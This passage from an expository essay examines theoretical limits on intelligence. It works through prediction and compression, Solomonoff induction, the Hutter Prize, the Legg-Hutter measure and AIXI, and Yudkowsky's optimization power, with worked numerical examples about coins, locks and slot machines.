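The guarantee fails if the prior gives the truth no weight. Hoff gives the example of a prior that allows only coins that always land heads or always land tails. If the flips then produce both heads and tails, the data have zero probability under the prior, so any answer to them is consistent with being Bayes-optimal.

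A wrong prior can do much more harm to an agent that acts than to a forecaster. Suppose the agent with ten plays gives only a 10 percent chance to machine B being the good one. Trying B is then worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 5.86 on average, so the agent plays A ten times and gets 6. If B pays every time, the agent has missed 4 of the 10 it could have won. A forecaster sees the next outcome whatever it predicted, but this agent never tries B, so it never gets the evidence that would correct its prior. Leike proves that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make Bayesian agents misbehave drastically.

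### What a more capable system could change

The proof takes the data as given, which is the condition a more capable system could most easily change. Such a system could put the coin on a precise balance to see whether one side is heavier, or film the flips and calculate how each will land. It would then predict far better than a person who has only the results of ten flips. Neither would violate the theorem, and the system would still have a limit, set by its own measurements.

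The prior is harder to improve. An observer can't work out what kinds of coins the mint produces by thinking longer about ten flips. He has to learn this from other coins, from someone who knows, or from a more general theory of how people make coins, and his beliefs about those sources also depend on a prior. Solomonoff induction is an attempt to end this regress with a prior that covers every computable explanation. "The best possible learner" has no definite meaning until a prior is chosen.

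The theorem also assumes unlimited computation, which is harmless for the coin but not in general. A problem with 300 unknown yes/no facts has 2³⁰⁰ possible solutions, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Unless the problem has structure that allows shortcuts, no physical computer can update a weight for each solution. Real learners therefore use approximations, and may fall far short of what their data would allow. More computing power or a better algorithm can then greatly improve a system's answers, even with the same data and prior.

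## Intelligence as prediction or compression

A forecaster watches a sequence, such as the letters of a book, and gives a probability to each possible next item before seeing it. Some researchers think intelligence consists mostly of doing this well for enough kinds of data. Predicting the letters of an encyclopedia takes knowledge of spelling, grammar, facts and arithmetic. After "23 × 47 =", a forecaster that can multiply will expect 1081, while one that can't has to spread its probability over many possible digits.

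Hutter has backed this view with money since 2006 through the Hutter Prize, which rewards people who compress text from Wikipedia into a smaller file than anyone before them. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, compression requires finding regularities in data, a difficult task that many researchers do for a living. Good predictions also help an agent choose its actions.

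### From predictions to shorter files

Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains why a compression contest is also a prediction contest. If a forecaster gives probability *p* to the item that comes next, that item's *surprisal* is −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of ½, 3 bits for ⅛ and 10 bits for 1/1,024. An ideal code uses the same number of bits to encode the item, so doubling the probability of the right item saves one bit, as He (2026) notes in *tufazip*.

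Arithmetic coding gets very close to this ideal. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and assigns the first nine tenths to heads and the rest to tails. If the coin lands heads, the coder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.9 and divides it in the same proportions. After heads, heads, tails, the remaining interval runs from 0.729 to 0.81. Its length, 0.081, is the product of the three probabilities, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1.

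The coder then writes a binary fraction that identifies the stretch. The fraction takes −log₂ 0.081, or about 3.6 bits, plus at most two more for rounding. The receiver runs the same forecaster, checks which part of the line contains the fraction, and recovers the flips one by one. The method saves nothing on three flips, but it encodes 1,000 flips of this coin in about 470 bits on average instead of 1,000.

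Conversely, every compressor contains an implicit forecast, because a code that uses 3 bits for an item in effect assigns it a probability of ⅛. Greene adds that developers train large language models to minimize the average surprisal of text, which makes them compressors by design.

This equivalence depends on measuring predictions by surprisal. A forecaster whose best guess is right more often may still compress worse. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, and one forecaster always gives its best guess a probability of 0.999 but is right only 90 percent of the time. It needs about 1 bit per item on average, because each mistake takes about 10 bits to encode. A forecaster that gives its best guess a probability of 0.8 and is right 80 percent of the time needs only 0.72 bits. *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Haddadi and Teahan, 2026) reports an unexpected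 result, in which a language model compressed some datasets worse than others although it modeled them more accurately. Such overconfidence is one possible reason.

### The entropy floor

Let *p* be the true probability of each outcome and *q* the probability that the forecaster gives it. The forecaster's average loss is the sum of −*p* log₂ *q* over all outcomes, which can be split into two parts:

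average loss = Σ −*p* log₂ *p* + Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*)

The first part is the entropy, which doesn't depend on the forecaster. The second part is the forecaster's error, which is zero if *q* equals *p* for every outcome and positive otherwise, because ln *x* never exceeds *x* − 1. So the entropy is the lowest possible average loss, which limits how good a forecaster can be. A forecaster reaches this limit by giving the true probabilities.

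A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits per flip. A forecaster that gives heads a probability of 0.5 loses 1 bit per flip, of which 0.53 is forecasting error. One that gives heads a probability of 0.99 loses 0.68 bits on average, of which 0.21 is error. Better forecasting can remove only the error, so the average loss cannot fall below 0.47 bits.

For the lock with 1,024 equally likely codes, the entropy is 10 bits. A forecaster that gives each code the same probability already has the lowest possible expected loss, so a more intelligent forecaster cannot do better unless it can ask questions first.

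Now suppose the owner picks a favorite code half the time, and otherwise picks one of the other 1,023 at random, so each of those has a probability of 1/2,046. The entropy is ½ × 1 + ½ × log₂ 2,046, or about 6 bits. A simple encoding achieves this average by writing 0 for the favorite, or 1 followed by ten more digits for any other code. A forecaster that still treats all codes as equally likely loses 10 bits, 4 of which are its own error. It could eliminate those 4 bits by learning the owner's habit, but no forecaster could eliminate the other 6 without evidence about which code the owner picked.

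### Solomonoff induction

In these examples the true probabilities are given, but a general forecaster has to learn them. Solomonoff induction, which starts from a prior over all programs, is the standard account of how well such a forecaster could possibly do.

Solomonoff's predictor assigns each program for a reference machine the probability of producing it by flipping a fair coin for each bit. That probability is 1/1,024 for a particular ten-bit program, and each additional bit halves it. The predictor gives a sequence the total probability of all the programs whose output begins with it. After seeing some data, it discards every program whose output doesn't match and predicts from those that remain.

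The log₂(1/*w*) limit on a mixture's excess loss also applies to Solomonoff's predictor. A program of *K* bits has a weight *w* of at least 2⁻ᴷ, so the predictor's total loss exceeds that program's by at most *K* bits, however long the sequence is. For example, a 144-bit Python instruction can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1. If the reference machine runs Python, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 144 bits on the entire string, while a forecaster that treats every digit as a coin flip loses a million bits.

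The predictor also makes few outright mistakes. Whenever it favors the wrong digit, it has given the right one a probability of at most ½, so it incurs a loss of at least one bit. It can therefore be wrong at most 144 times in this example. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states the general result that, on any sequence a program can print, the number of errors is at most the length of the shortest such program.

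If the data are partly random, the same argument applies to the program that computes their true probabilities. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor's average loss over a million observations is within 0.001 bits of the entropy. In the long run, Solomonoff induction's average loss approaches the entropy, the lowest average loss possible, for every computable source of data.

It can do much worse on short sequences. A forecaster that has already learned a lot may beat it by up to the length of that forecaster's program, which is 8 trillion bits for a one-terabyte program. The choice of reference machine also matters here, because it can add a large constant to the bound. Leike and Hutter point out that if the machine's shortest program for a sequence is longer than *m* bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than *m* errors in the first *m* predictions.

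No computer program can match Solomonoff's predictor on all computable data. For any forecasting program, we can write a second program that runs the first and always prints the digit to which it assigns a lower probability. The forecaster loses at least one bit on every digit of this sequence. Solomonoff's predictor loses only a limited number of bits in total, because the sequence has a short description consisting of the forecaster's program and a few extra instructions. Another program can predict this sequence perfectly, but the same method produces a different sequence that it fails to predict. So every forecasting program fails on some data that another program can predict.

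### Estimates of the floor for text

Nobody knows the true probabilities of human writing, so researchers can only estimate the limit on how well it can be predicted. One way is to see how far people can compress it. Hutter's contest uses the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. A contestant's score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that restores it. If the program's size didn't count, a contestant could put the whole text in the program and submit an empty file.

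According to the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the model that best predicts future data is the one with the smallest sum of its own length and the length of the data once encoded. This sum is also an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the text. Since a single file has no entropy of its own, its Kolmogorov complexity serves as the lower limit on its compressed size.

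The Prize record was 116.7 million bytes in 2019, before the first award for this file. By September 2024, after four awards, it was 110.8 million bytes, or about 0.89 bits for each byte of the original, and this was still the record in June 2026. An improvement of 5 percent in five years might suggest that the record was close to the smallest possible size.

But progress on the same text has since been much faster outside the contest. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs without the Prize's limits on memory and running time. In March 2026 the smallest total it listed was 107.3 million bytes. By November a program called cmix-neif had reduced this to 89.35 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*. That is a 17 percent reduction in eight months, to about 0.71 bits per byte. An estimate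 of the floor based on the slow progress before 2026 would therefore have been too high, and the new total may also be far above the floor.

Tufazip, He's own program, is a neural network that starts with little knowledge and learns as it works through the text. The receiver's copy repeats the same learning, so the compressed file doesn't have to include what the network learned. Every early mistake adds to the total size, so a network that learns faster produces a smaller file. This makes compression partly a measure of sample efficiency. When He started from a larger trained network, the encoded text shrank to 99.17 million bytes, but including the network made the total larger than if tufazip had started with no training.

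*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on gwern.net, objects that counting a model's size in its score excludes the large models behind recent progress in AI. A model that is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte needs about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size. The essay proposes testing forecasters on edits people make to Wikipedia after the entries are in, because the forecasters can't have memorized that text. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, doubts whether a better score means more intelligence, because engineers could fit a program very closely to the prize's one file.

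Another way to estimate a floor is to extrapolate from models of different sizes. A *scaling law* is a formula that relates a language model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. Such formulas often include a constant, the *irreducible loss*, which is the loss that remains as size and data go to infinity.

This constant can depend heavily on the choice of formula. For example, three models, each ten times the size of the one before, might have losses of 3, 2.5 and 2.25 bits. If every tenfold increase in size halves the gap between the loss and the constant, the constant is 2 bits. But the formula 1.5 + 3/(*k* + 2), where *k* is the number of tenfold increases, fits the three losses equally well and has a constant of 1.5 bits. The two formulas predict losses of 2.125 and 2.1 bits for the next model, so even another expensive experiment might not show which is right. And if models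 of this type can't learn some pattern at any size, the constant includes the resulting loss as well as the entropy.

### Hard problems in the last fraction of a bit

Even if the best forecasters were within a few hundredths of a bit of the floor, intelligence might not be close to its limit, because some of the most demanding skills may have only a tiny effect on the average loss. A forecaster that can't multiply and gives every digit equal probability loses about 13 bits on a four-digit product. If such a product appears once in 10,000 characters, learning to multiply lowers the average loss by 0.0013 bits per character, which a slightly better model of punctuation might also do. That is less than 0.2 percent of the 0.71 bits per byte in the record above.

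This objection concerns the scale and leaves the floor in place, because equal reductions in loss may require very unequal gains in ability. The weight given to each skill also depends on the data. Skill at multiplication would account for most of the possible compression in a file of multiplication problems, but it counts for little in Wikipedia, where articles rarely involve it.

Some evidence suggests that loss tracks broader ability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) found a close correlation between how well language models compressed text and their average scores on other tests. If the relation stayed linear down to the entropy floor, the floor would also limit those scores. But a trend among models from 2024 or earlier is weak evidence about models near the floor, where most of the easy improvements in compression have already been made.

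Yudkowsky gives an example where predicting a text is far harder than writing it. A *hash function* turns any text into a short string of digits. Calculating the hash takes a fraction of a second, but for a good hash function, nobody knows a better way to recover the text than trying candidates one by one. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. The writer calculated each hash from its text, but a predictor reading from left to right sees the hash first and has to work out the text.

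If the text consists of 100 random bits and its hash has 256, a forecaster with unlimited computing power loses only 100 bits on the pair. It can compute which 2¹⁰⁰ hashes are possible and, after seeing one, find the matching text. A practical forecaster can't search 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. It loses about 256 bits on the hash, which it can't distinguish from random bits, and another 100 on the text. An ordinary person with a laptop can therefore produce a page that would take an astronomical amount of computation to predict as well as possible. So human ability is not an upper limit for a system that learns to predict human writing.

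For hashes, the gap between 356 and 100 bits probably has little to do with what real systems can achieve, because cryptographers design hashes to be hard to reverse and nobody will build that forecaster. A similar gap may be more relevant to real systems for other text that is easier to write than to predict, such as a report of an experiment. The experimenter only has to copy down the result, while a forecaster has to anticipate it, and better scientific understanding could help with that.

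The hash also shows a difference between prediction and compression. A compressor can read the whole page before it writes anything, so it can store the 100 bits of text with an instruction to calculate the hash and print it first. Any laptop can carry out that instruction. Predicting from left to right and compressing the whole file have the same limit when computation is unlimited, but one may be much easier than the other when computation is limited.

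### Weather and the limits of measurement

Entropy also depends on what the forecaster can observe. A lock's code has zero entropy for someone who saw the owner set it. More information never raises entropy on average, so an apparent floor on prediction error may only reflect poor instruments.

Weather forecasts show how hard it can be to tell the difference. If errors in the initial measurements doubled every two days, halving those errors would extend useful forecasts by two days, and measurements a thousand times as precise would extend them by about 20 days. With good enough instruments, forecasters could then make useful forecasts any number of days ahead.

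But errors in small eddies may grow faster than errors in large weather systems, so that each further gain in precision extends the forecast by less. If the first halving of the error adds two days to the forecast, the second adds one day, the third half a day, and so on, all possible halvings together add only four days. No forecaster could then predict the weather beyond a fixed limit, even with unlimited computing power and instruments of any finite precision.

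Forecasters can't determine which of these patterns holds just by building a better model. If a new model beats its rivals using the same measurements, the rivals' errors were above the floor, but forecasters still don't know how far above it the new model's errors are. To find out, they need to know how errors grow at scales smaller than their instruments can measure.

### A score that grows with the task

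Compressing a fixed file has a limit because the file contains a fixed amount of information. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, also uses description length but gets a score with no upper limit. Choi defines the *intelligence density* of a system as

log₂ *N* / *C*

where *N* is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce and *C* is the length of its description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other.

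A table of all products of one-digit numbers has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. The schoolbook method of multiplication takes about 800 bits to describe, including the table. It can multiply numbers of any length, and for factors of *n* digits Choi puts log₂ *N* at about 6.6*n*. Its density is about 0.08 for ten-digit factors and about 8 for thousand-digit factors, and it keeps growing with *n*. By Choi's definition, a system *knows* a subject if its density grows without limit while its description stays the same.

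The program's score rises because the evaluator counts longer problems, even though the program itself doesn't improve. Choi also doesn't include the scratch paper needed to solve those problems in *C*. For factors of a fixed length, the score again has an upper limit, because *N* is fixed and *C* can't be smaller than the shortest program that does the task.

The unlimited growth also doesn't help to rank systems, because on Choi's account the densities of both a program that adds numbers and a human brain grow without limit. At any fixed size of problem, a short program for a single task can have a higher density than the brain, whose description Choi puts at about 10¹⁴ bits. Choi accepts this as a consequence of the brain's breadth, but it means that a higher density is often a sign of specialization rather than of what most people would call intelligence.

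## Intelligence as achieving goals across many environments

People and animals use their intelligence to get what they want, as well as to make predictions. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) took what was common to the definitions of intelligence they had collected and turned it into a formula for how well an agent reaches its goals across many different environments.

Legg and Hutter argue that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. An agent also has to find out what its goal is. They don't want to assume that it understands language, so they use rewards to convey the goal, as animal trainers do. An environment can give a reward for winning a game, solving a puzzle or almost anything else.

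The range of environments has to be wide because skill at one task may be useless elsewhere. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would need its engineers to adapt it to the new rules. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. They know of no law of physics that falls outside this class.

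There are infinitely many such environments, and they can't all have equal weight because, as Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) note in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, no uniform distribution over the whole numbers exists. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments to favor agents that apply Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The more complicated formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, where *k* is the position in the series, fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next, which an intelligence test would mark wrong.

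The weights depend only on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty, and a simple environment isn't always easy. A complex environment can also be easy, if it has an elaborate structure but gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

### The formula

The Legg-Hutter score of an agent is

Σ 2⁻ᴷ × V

where the sum runs over all the environments. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so each extra bit in its shortest program halves its weight. V is the total reward that the agent can expect there.

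Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. This keeps the sum finite and also settles how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly learns to get 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1 at every step. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 steps but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000, so which agent is better depends on how far ahead one looks. Under the cap, an environment can't give a reward of 1 at every step forever, so the way it spreads its limited reward over time determines which agent scores higher.

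Suppose three environments have weights of ½, ¼ and ⅛. The first gives a reward for pressing a red button, the second for pressing a red and a green button in turn, and the third for winning at chess. A chess computer that can do nothing else competes with a simple learner that can't play chess.

| Environment | Weight | Chess computer's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red button | ½ | 0 | 0.9 |
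| Alternating buttons | ¼ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | ⅛ | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.125 | 0.65 |

The learner scores much higher, which fits Legg and Hutter's view that Deep Blue has very little universal intelligence. An agent that mastered all three environments would score 0.875 on them. In reality, chess would count for far less than ⅛, because nobody can describe its rules in three bits. If its shortest program had 1,000 bits, perfect play would add only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to an agent's score.

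### AIXI

The weights add up to no more than 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. The score is then the reward an agent can expect in an environment picked at random using these weights, without being told which one it is. This is the problem of the two slot machines with infinitely many possibilities instead of two. The best agent is the Bayes-optimal one for this prior, which Hutter had already described and named AIXI.

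At each step, AIXI gives a weight to each program that fits everything it has seen so far, as Solomonoff's predictor does. For each possible next action, it calculates the weighted average of future reward over those programs, assuming it will choose the best action at every later step. It takes the action with the highest average, observes the result and repeats the process.

AIXI has the top score by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from Hutter's earlier ranking of agents, which he had designed to reflect AIXI's equations. Its top score therefore isn't evidence that it would beat other designs on an independent test of intelligence. But many researchers still use it as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, treats universal AI as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. *Embedded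 Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Even if a program could, calculating the expected rewards exactly would be infeasible.

As with any Bayes-optimal agent, the top score is only an average, so the agent that achieves it can still do worse than a less intelligent one in some environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets the note only by saying yes. After twelve rounds any intelligent player will say yes, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

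### Why no agent can score 1

Leike and Hutter use two extreme environments to show that every score lies strictly between 0 and 1. In the one they call heaven, an agent gets the full reward at every step whatever it does. In hell, it never gets any. Programs can simulate both environments, so both have some weight in the score. Because no agent gets any reward in hell, the top score is below 1 by at least hell's weight. No agent scores 0, since even the worst gets the full reward in heaven. If each environment had a weight of 1/16, all scores would lie between 1/16 and 15/16.

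Conflicts between environments lower the ceiling further. Suppose there are only two environments, with weights of ⅔ and ⅓. The first pays 1 if the agent's first action is "left" and nothing if it is "right", and the second does the opposite. An agent that goes left with probability *p* scores

⅔*p* + ⅓(1 − *p*) = ⅓ + ⅓*p*

which is at most ⅔, when the agent always goes left. An agent that knew in advance which environment it was in would get 1 every time. As with the slot machines, the missing third is the price of not knowing.

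The agent loses much less if it can correct its mistake. Suppose the correct choice gives a reward of 0.1 at each of ten steps, and the agent can switch at any time. It tries left first. If left is correct, it receives a total reward of 1, and if not, it switches after the first step and receives 0.9. Its score is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 0.9, or about 0.97.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built such opposites into a practical test. They used randomly generated programs as environments and ran each one twice, with gains and losses reversed the second time. An agent that acts at random scores zero on average, because whatever it gains in one version it loses in the other. An agent that learns from its rewards can do well in both.

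Leike and Hutter prove that whenever two agents would act differently at some point, there is an environment that from then on gives the first agent the maximum reward and the second none, so the second cannot learn to do better. They call these "buddy environments", and every agent has them. So no agent, including AIXI, does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some.

### Five questions for the lock

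The lock with 1,024 equally likely codes combines many such conflicts. We can treat each code as a separate environment that gives a reward of 1 if the agent opens the lock. An agent that always tries a particular code will succeed in that code's environment, but no agent limited to five questions can succeed in all 1,024.

There are only 2⁵ = 32 possible sequences of five answers, so the agent can open the lock for at most 32 of the 1,024 codes, a chance of 1 in 32. An agent that halves the list of codes five times and then guesses reaches this limit, and AIXI could do no better.

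If this lock had a weight of ⅛ in the Legg-Hutter score, it could add at most 1/256 to any agent's total.

### How programs get close to the top score

No program can reach AIXI's score, but Leike and Hutter prove in their Theorem 11 that programs can get arbitrarily close to it. Their version of the measure gives later rewards less weight (*discounting*) instead of capping total reward.

If each step counts for 5 percent less than the one before, all the steps after the 90th together carry less than 1 percent of the total weight, because 0.95⁹⁰ is about 0.0099. No program can run AIXI itself, but a program can contain a finite table that lists AIXI's action for every possible history of the first 90 steps. If the program follows the table for 90 steps and then repeats a single action forever, it earns the same expected reward as AIXI over those 90 steps, so its score is within 0.01 of AIXI's.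 A table for 135 steps brings it within 0.001.

The table would be very large. If the agent could receive only two different observations at each step, a table for 90 steps would need about 10²⁷ entries. The proof also shows that the right table exists but doesn't give a way to find it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how to approximate the best achievable value in a generalized version of AIXI, by evaluating all policies in parallel and keeping the highest value found so far. But this doesn't show how far that value is below the best achievable one.

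A program that reads its actions from a table doesn't reason or plan while it runs. On Chollet's view it has skill without intelligence, because someone else put the answers in. Legg and Hutter would call it intelligent if it could solve a huge range of problems. They say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Their measure therefore ranks agents by what they do, and ignores how they do it and what resources they use.

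The table also relies on discounting, because the program can be useless after step 90 and still lose at most a hundredth of a point. A stricter test would require an agent to act almost as well as possible after every history, however long. Leike proves that, for some reference machines, no program can pass that test if the allowed error is small enough, because it would have to solve problems as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

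So real machines fall far short of the maximum Legg-Hutter score because the table is so large and a compact program that does nearly as well is hard to find, not because AIXI is uncomputable.

### How much of the ceiling is built in

Hutter says the theory suggests that intelligence has an upper bound, which at face value would make an intelligence explosion impossible. But some upper bound follows from the definition itself, which limits the total reward in each environment to 1 and the sum of the weights to 1, so no agent can score more than 1. Rating weightlifters by a weighted average of marks between 0 and 1 would put a ceiling on measured strength in the same way.

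There are good reasons for both choices. If every environment had a weight of 1, an agent that got 0.9 in each would have an infinite score, and so would one that got 0.1. The cap on reward is harder to justify, since nothing in the universe obviously imposes one. Legg and Hutter reply that rewards come from a goal system that interprets the state of the world, not from the physical world itself, and that this system can include a cap.

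The upper limit on the score is partly a convention. In Legg and Veness's test, the reward at each step lies between −100 and 100, so the average reward per step can't exceed 100. If they had used a range of −1,000 to 1,000, the limit would be ten times as high without any change in the agents.

The gap between the best agent that doesn't know its environment and one that does is a real finding, because the ratio of their expected rewards doesn't depend on the units. If the reward for opening the lock were 1,000 instead of 1, the best expected reward without the code after five questions would rise from 1/32 to 1,000/32. An agent that knew the code would get 1,000, so the best agent without it would still get 1/32 as much.

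A cap on reward doesn't guarantee that any agent reaches the maximum. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 − 1/*t* if it first presses a button at step *t*, and nothing if it never does. Pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, and pressing at step 1,000 gives 0.999. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever gives nothing, so no strategy is best. Leike and Hutter rule out such cases by discounting later rewards and allowing only finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. Under those conditions, an agent with the top score always exists.

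### Reward without a cap

If pressing the button at step *t* gives a reward of *t* instead of 1 − 1/*t*, the reward no longer has an upper limit. An agent that waits until step 1,000,000 gets 1,000,000. But this scale measures only how long an agent waits, so a timer could beat any given agent by waiting one step longer.

Without an upper limit on utility, expected utility cannot be used to compare agents across all computable environments. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) studied agents whose utility is a computable function of what they perceive and has no upper limit. He proved that the expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined, provided that the prior gives every computable environment some weight and that a program can calculate a lower bound on each weight.

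The reason is that short programs can specify enormous rewards. In Python, 9\*\*9 is about 387 million, while 9\*\*9\*\*9 has about 370 million digits. The three extra characters add 24 bits to the program, which reduces its weight by a factor of about 17 million but increases the reward by vastly more. There are infinitely many environments in which weight times reward is at least 1, so the sum of these products has no finite value. Making the weights shrink faster doesn't help as long as a program can calculate how fast they shrink, because the largest rewards that programs can specify grow faster than any computable function.

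De Blanc's proof uses environments that give these jackpots whatever the agent does. So if losses are limited, AIXI and an agent that never moves both have infinite expected reward. If losses can be just as large, neither has a defined expected reward. Either way, the score can't show which agent is more intelligent.

An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), similarly showed that for a computable utility function, expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded. De Blanc notes that the simplest remedy is to restore the bound. He also lists ways to keep rewards unlimited, such as considering fewer environments or using a utility function that no program can compute.

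The score may have a ceiling even if rewards are unlimited. Suppose the environments are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and environment *n* has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and a maximum reward of *n*. Rewards can be arbitrarily large, but an agent's expected reward can't exceed ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + …, which adds up to 2. For the score to be unlimited, the rewards that better agents can win must grow fast enough to outweigh the shrinking weights, but not so fast that every agent's score becomes infinite.

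## Intelligence as optimization power

Yudkowsky describes an intelligent agent as one that steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. Someone watching a chess grandmaster play a beginner can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he proposes to ignore the moves and count how few of the possible outcomes would have been at least as good for the agent as the one it brought about. He prefers this measure to average utility because utilities have no natural unit, as he explains in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). Adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities or multiplying them by 5 doesn't change its preferences, so we can't use average utility to tell which of two agents with different goals is more intelligent.

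The measure needs a ranking of the outcomes from the agent's point of view and a way to count them:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the actual one / all possible outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good as the one achieved, a share of ¼, so the agent has exerted 2 bits of optimization power. Each further bit halves the share. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because even simple achievements are very unlikely to happen by chance. A one-in-a-trillion outcome takes only about 40 bits, while typing a particular sentence of 100 letters takes 470.

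For the lock, we can treat each code the agent could enter on its one attempt as an outcome. Only one of the 1,024 codes opens the lock, so opening it is worth 10 bits. With 1,048,576 codes, it would be worth 20 bits. If the lock stays shut, every possible outcome is at least as good as the actual one, so the agent gets 0 bits.

An agent that guesses a code correctly also gets 10 bits, so a single outcome can reflect luck. Over many attempts, the guesser averages about 0.01 bits. An agent that asks five questions before guessing succeeds about once in 32 attempts and averages 0.31 bits, and one that asks ten questions always gets 10 bits.

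### Where the ceiling lies

The share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one includes the actual one, so with *N* possible outcomes it can't be smaller than 1/*N*, and optimization power can't exceed log₂ *N*. For the lock, the limit is 10 bits, and any agent that finds the code by halving the list reaches it. A far more intelligent agent would also get 10 bits, because no outcome is better than an open lock. The limit is lower if several outcomes tie for best. If the lock accepted any of four codes, for example, the limit would be 8 bits.

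The maximum score rises with the number of possible outcomes. If opening one lock scores 10 bits, opening 100 separate locks scores 1,000, because the shares multiply and their logarithms add. An agent that opens all 100 by the method it used for one scores a hundred times as much without being any cleverer. The score has a ceiling in any world with a fixed, finite number of distinguishable outcomes, but it can grow without limit if new locks keep appearing.

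There may also be no ceiling when outcomes vary continuously. Suppose an agent wants to place a pointer as close as possible to the middle of a one-meter scale. If it misses by 1 cm, 2 percent of the positions are at least as good, so it scores 5.6 bits. If it misses by 1 mm, the share is 0.2 percent and the score is 9 bits. Every tenfold gain in precision adds another 3.3 bits, and a perfect placement would score infinitely many bits. But if the best instrument can't distinguish positions less than a thousandth of a millimeter apart, there are about a million outcomes and the ceiling is about 20 bits. And if the agent is equally satisfied with any position within 1 mm of the middle, it can't score more than 9 bits, however good its instruments are.

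An easy task can score high on optimization power. In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a reader named Toby imagines an agent that must output ten million identical binary digits. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits, although a program of a few lines can achieve it. Writing ten million digits that encode a pleasant song is worth fewer bits because far more strings qualify, but it seems much harder.

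Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems trivial because people immediately think of the short program. An agent that tried strings at random and learned only whether each one passed would find that task harder than the song. He measures difficulty against random selection, and he thinks that what people find impressive is a more complicated quantity.

### How much an observation is worth

An agent often has to observe the world before it can change it as it wants. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, studied how much a controller, a device that moves a system towards a target state, gains from observation. Some controllers, such as a hand brake, work without any information about the system. Others first observe its state and then choose an action, which engineers call *feedback*. If we measure uncertainty about the state by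 its entropy, the theorem is

entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy removable without observing + bits observed

For example, suppose ten coins are each equally likely to show heads or tails, so their entropy is 10 bits. A robot's goal is to make them all show heads, and it can only turn coins over. Turning over a coin it can't see achieves nothing, since the coin is still equally likely to show either side. If the robot sees four of the coins, it can turn over any tails among them, which reduces the entropy to 6 bits and raises the chance of ten heads from 1/1,024 to 1/64. A more intelligent robot with the same view couldn't do better. If the robot sees all ten coins but misreads each with probability 0.11, each observation provides only half a bit of information, and 5 bits of entropy remain after it has acted.

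To prove the theorem, we can consider each possible observation separately. An observation reduces the average uncertainty by the number of bits it provides. The action that follows can't remove more uncertainty than the best action chosen without observation could.

The best action chosen without observation may already remove all the uncertainty. A press that forces ten coins to show heads, however they lay before, removes all ten bits without observing anything. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success. A robot whose goal is ten heads but which reliably produces ten tails has removed all the uncertainty, yet its optimization power is zero.

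An observed bit can add far more than one bit of optimization power, although the theorem seems to imply that it can't. Suppose that the lock with 1,024 codes guards a control panel for 1,000 switches, each of which is on or off at random. The panel can set every switch to either position, and only one pattern satisfies the agent. An agent that has to guess the code gets in once in 1,024 attempts, so it averages about 1 bit. An agent that has learned the code always gets 1,000 bits, or about 100 for each of the ten bits it observed.

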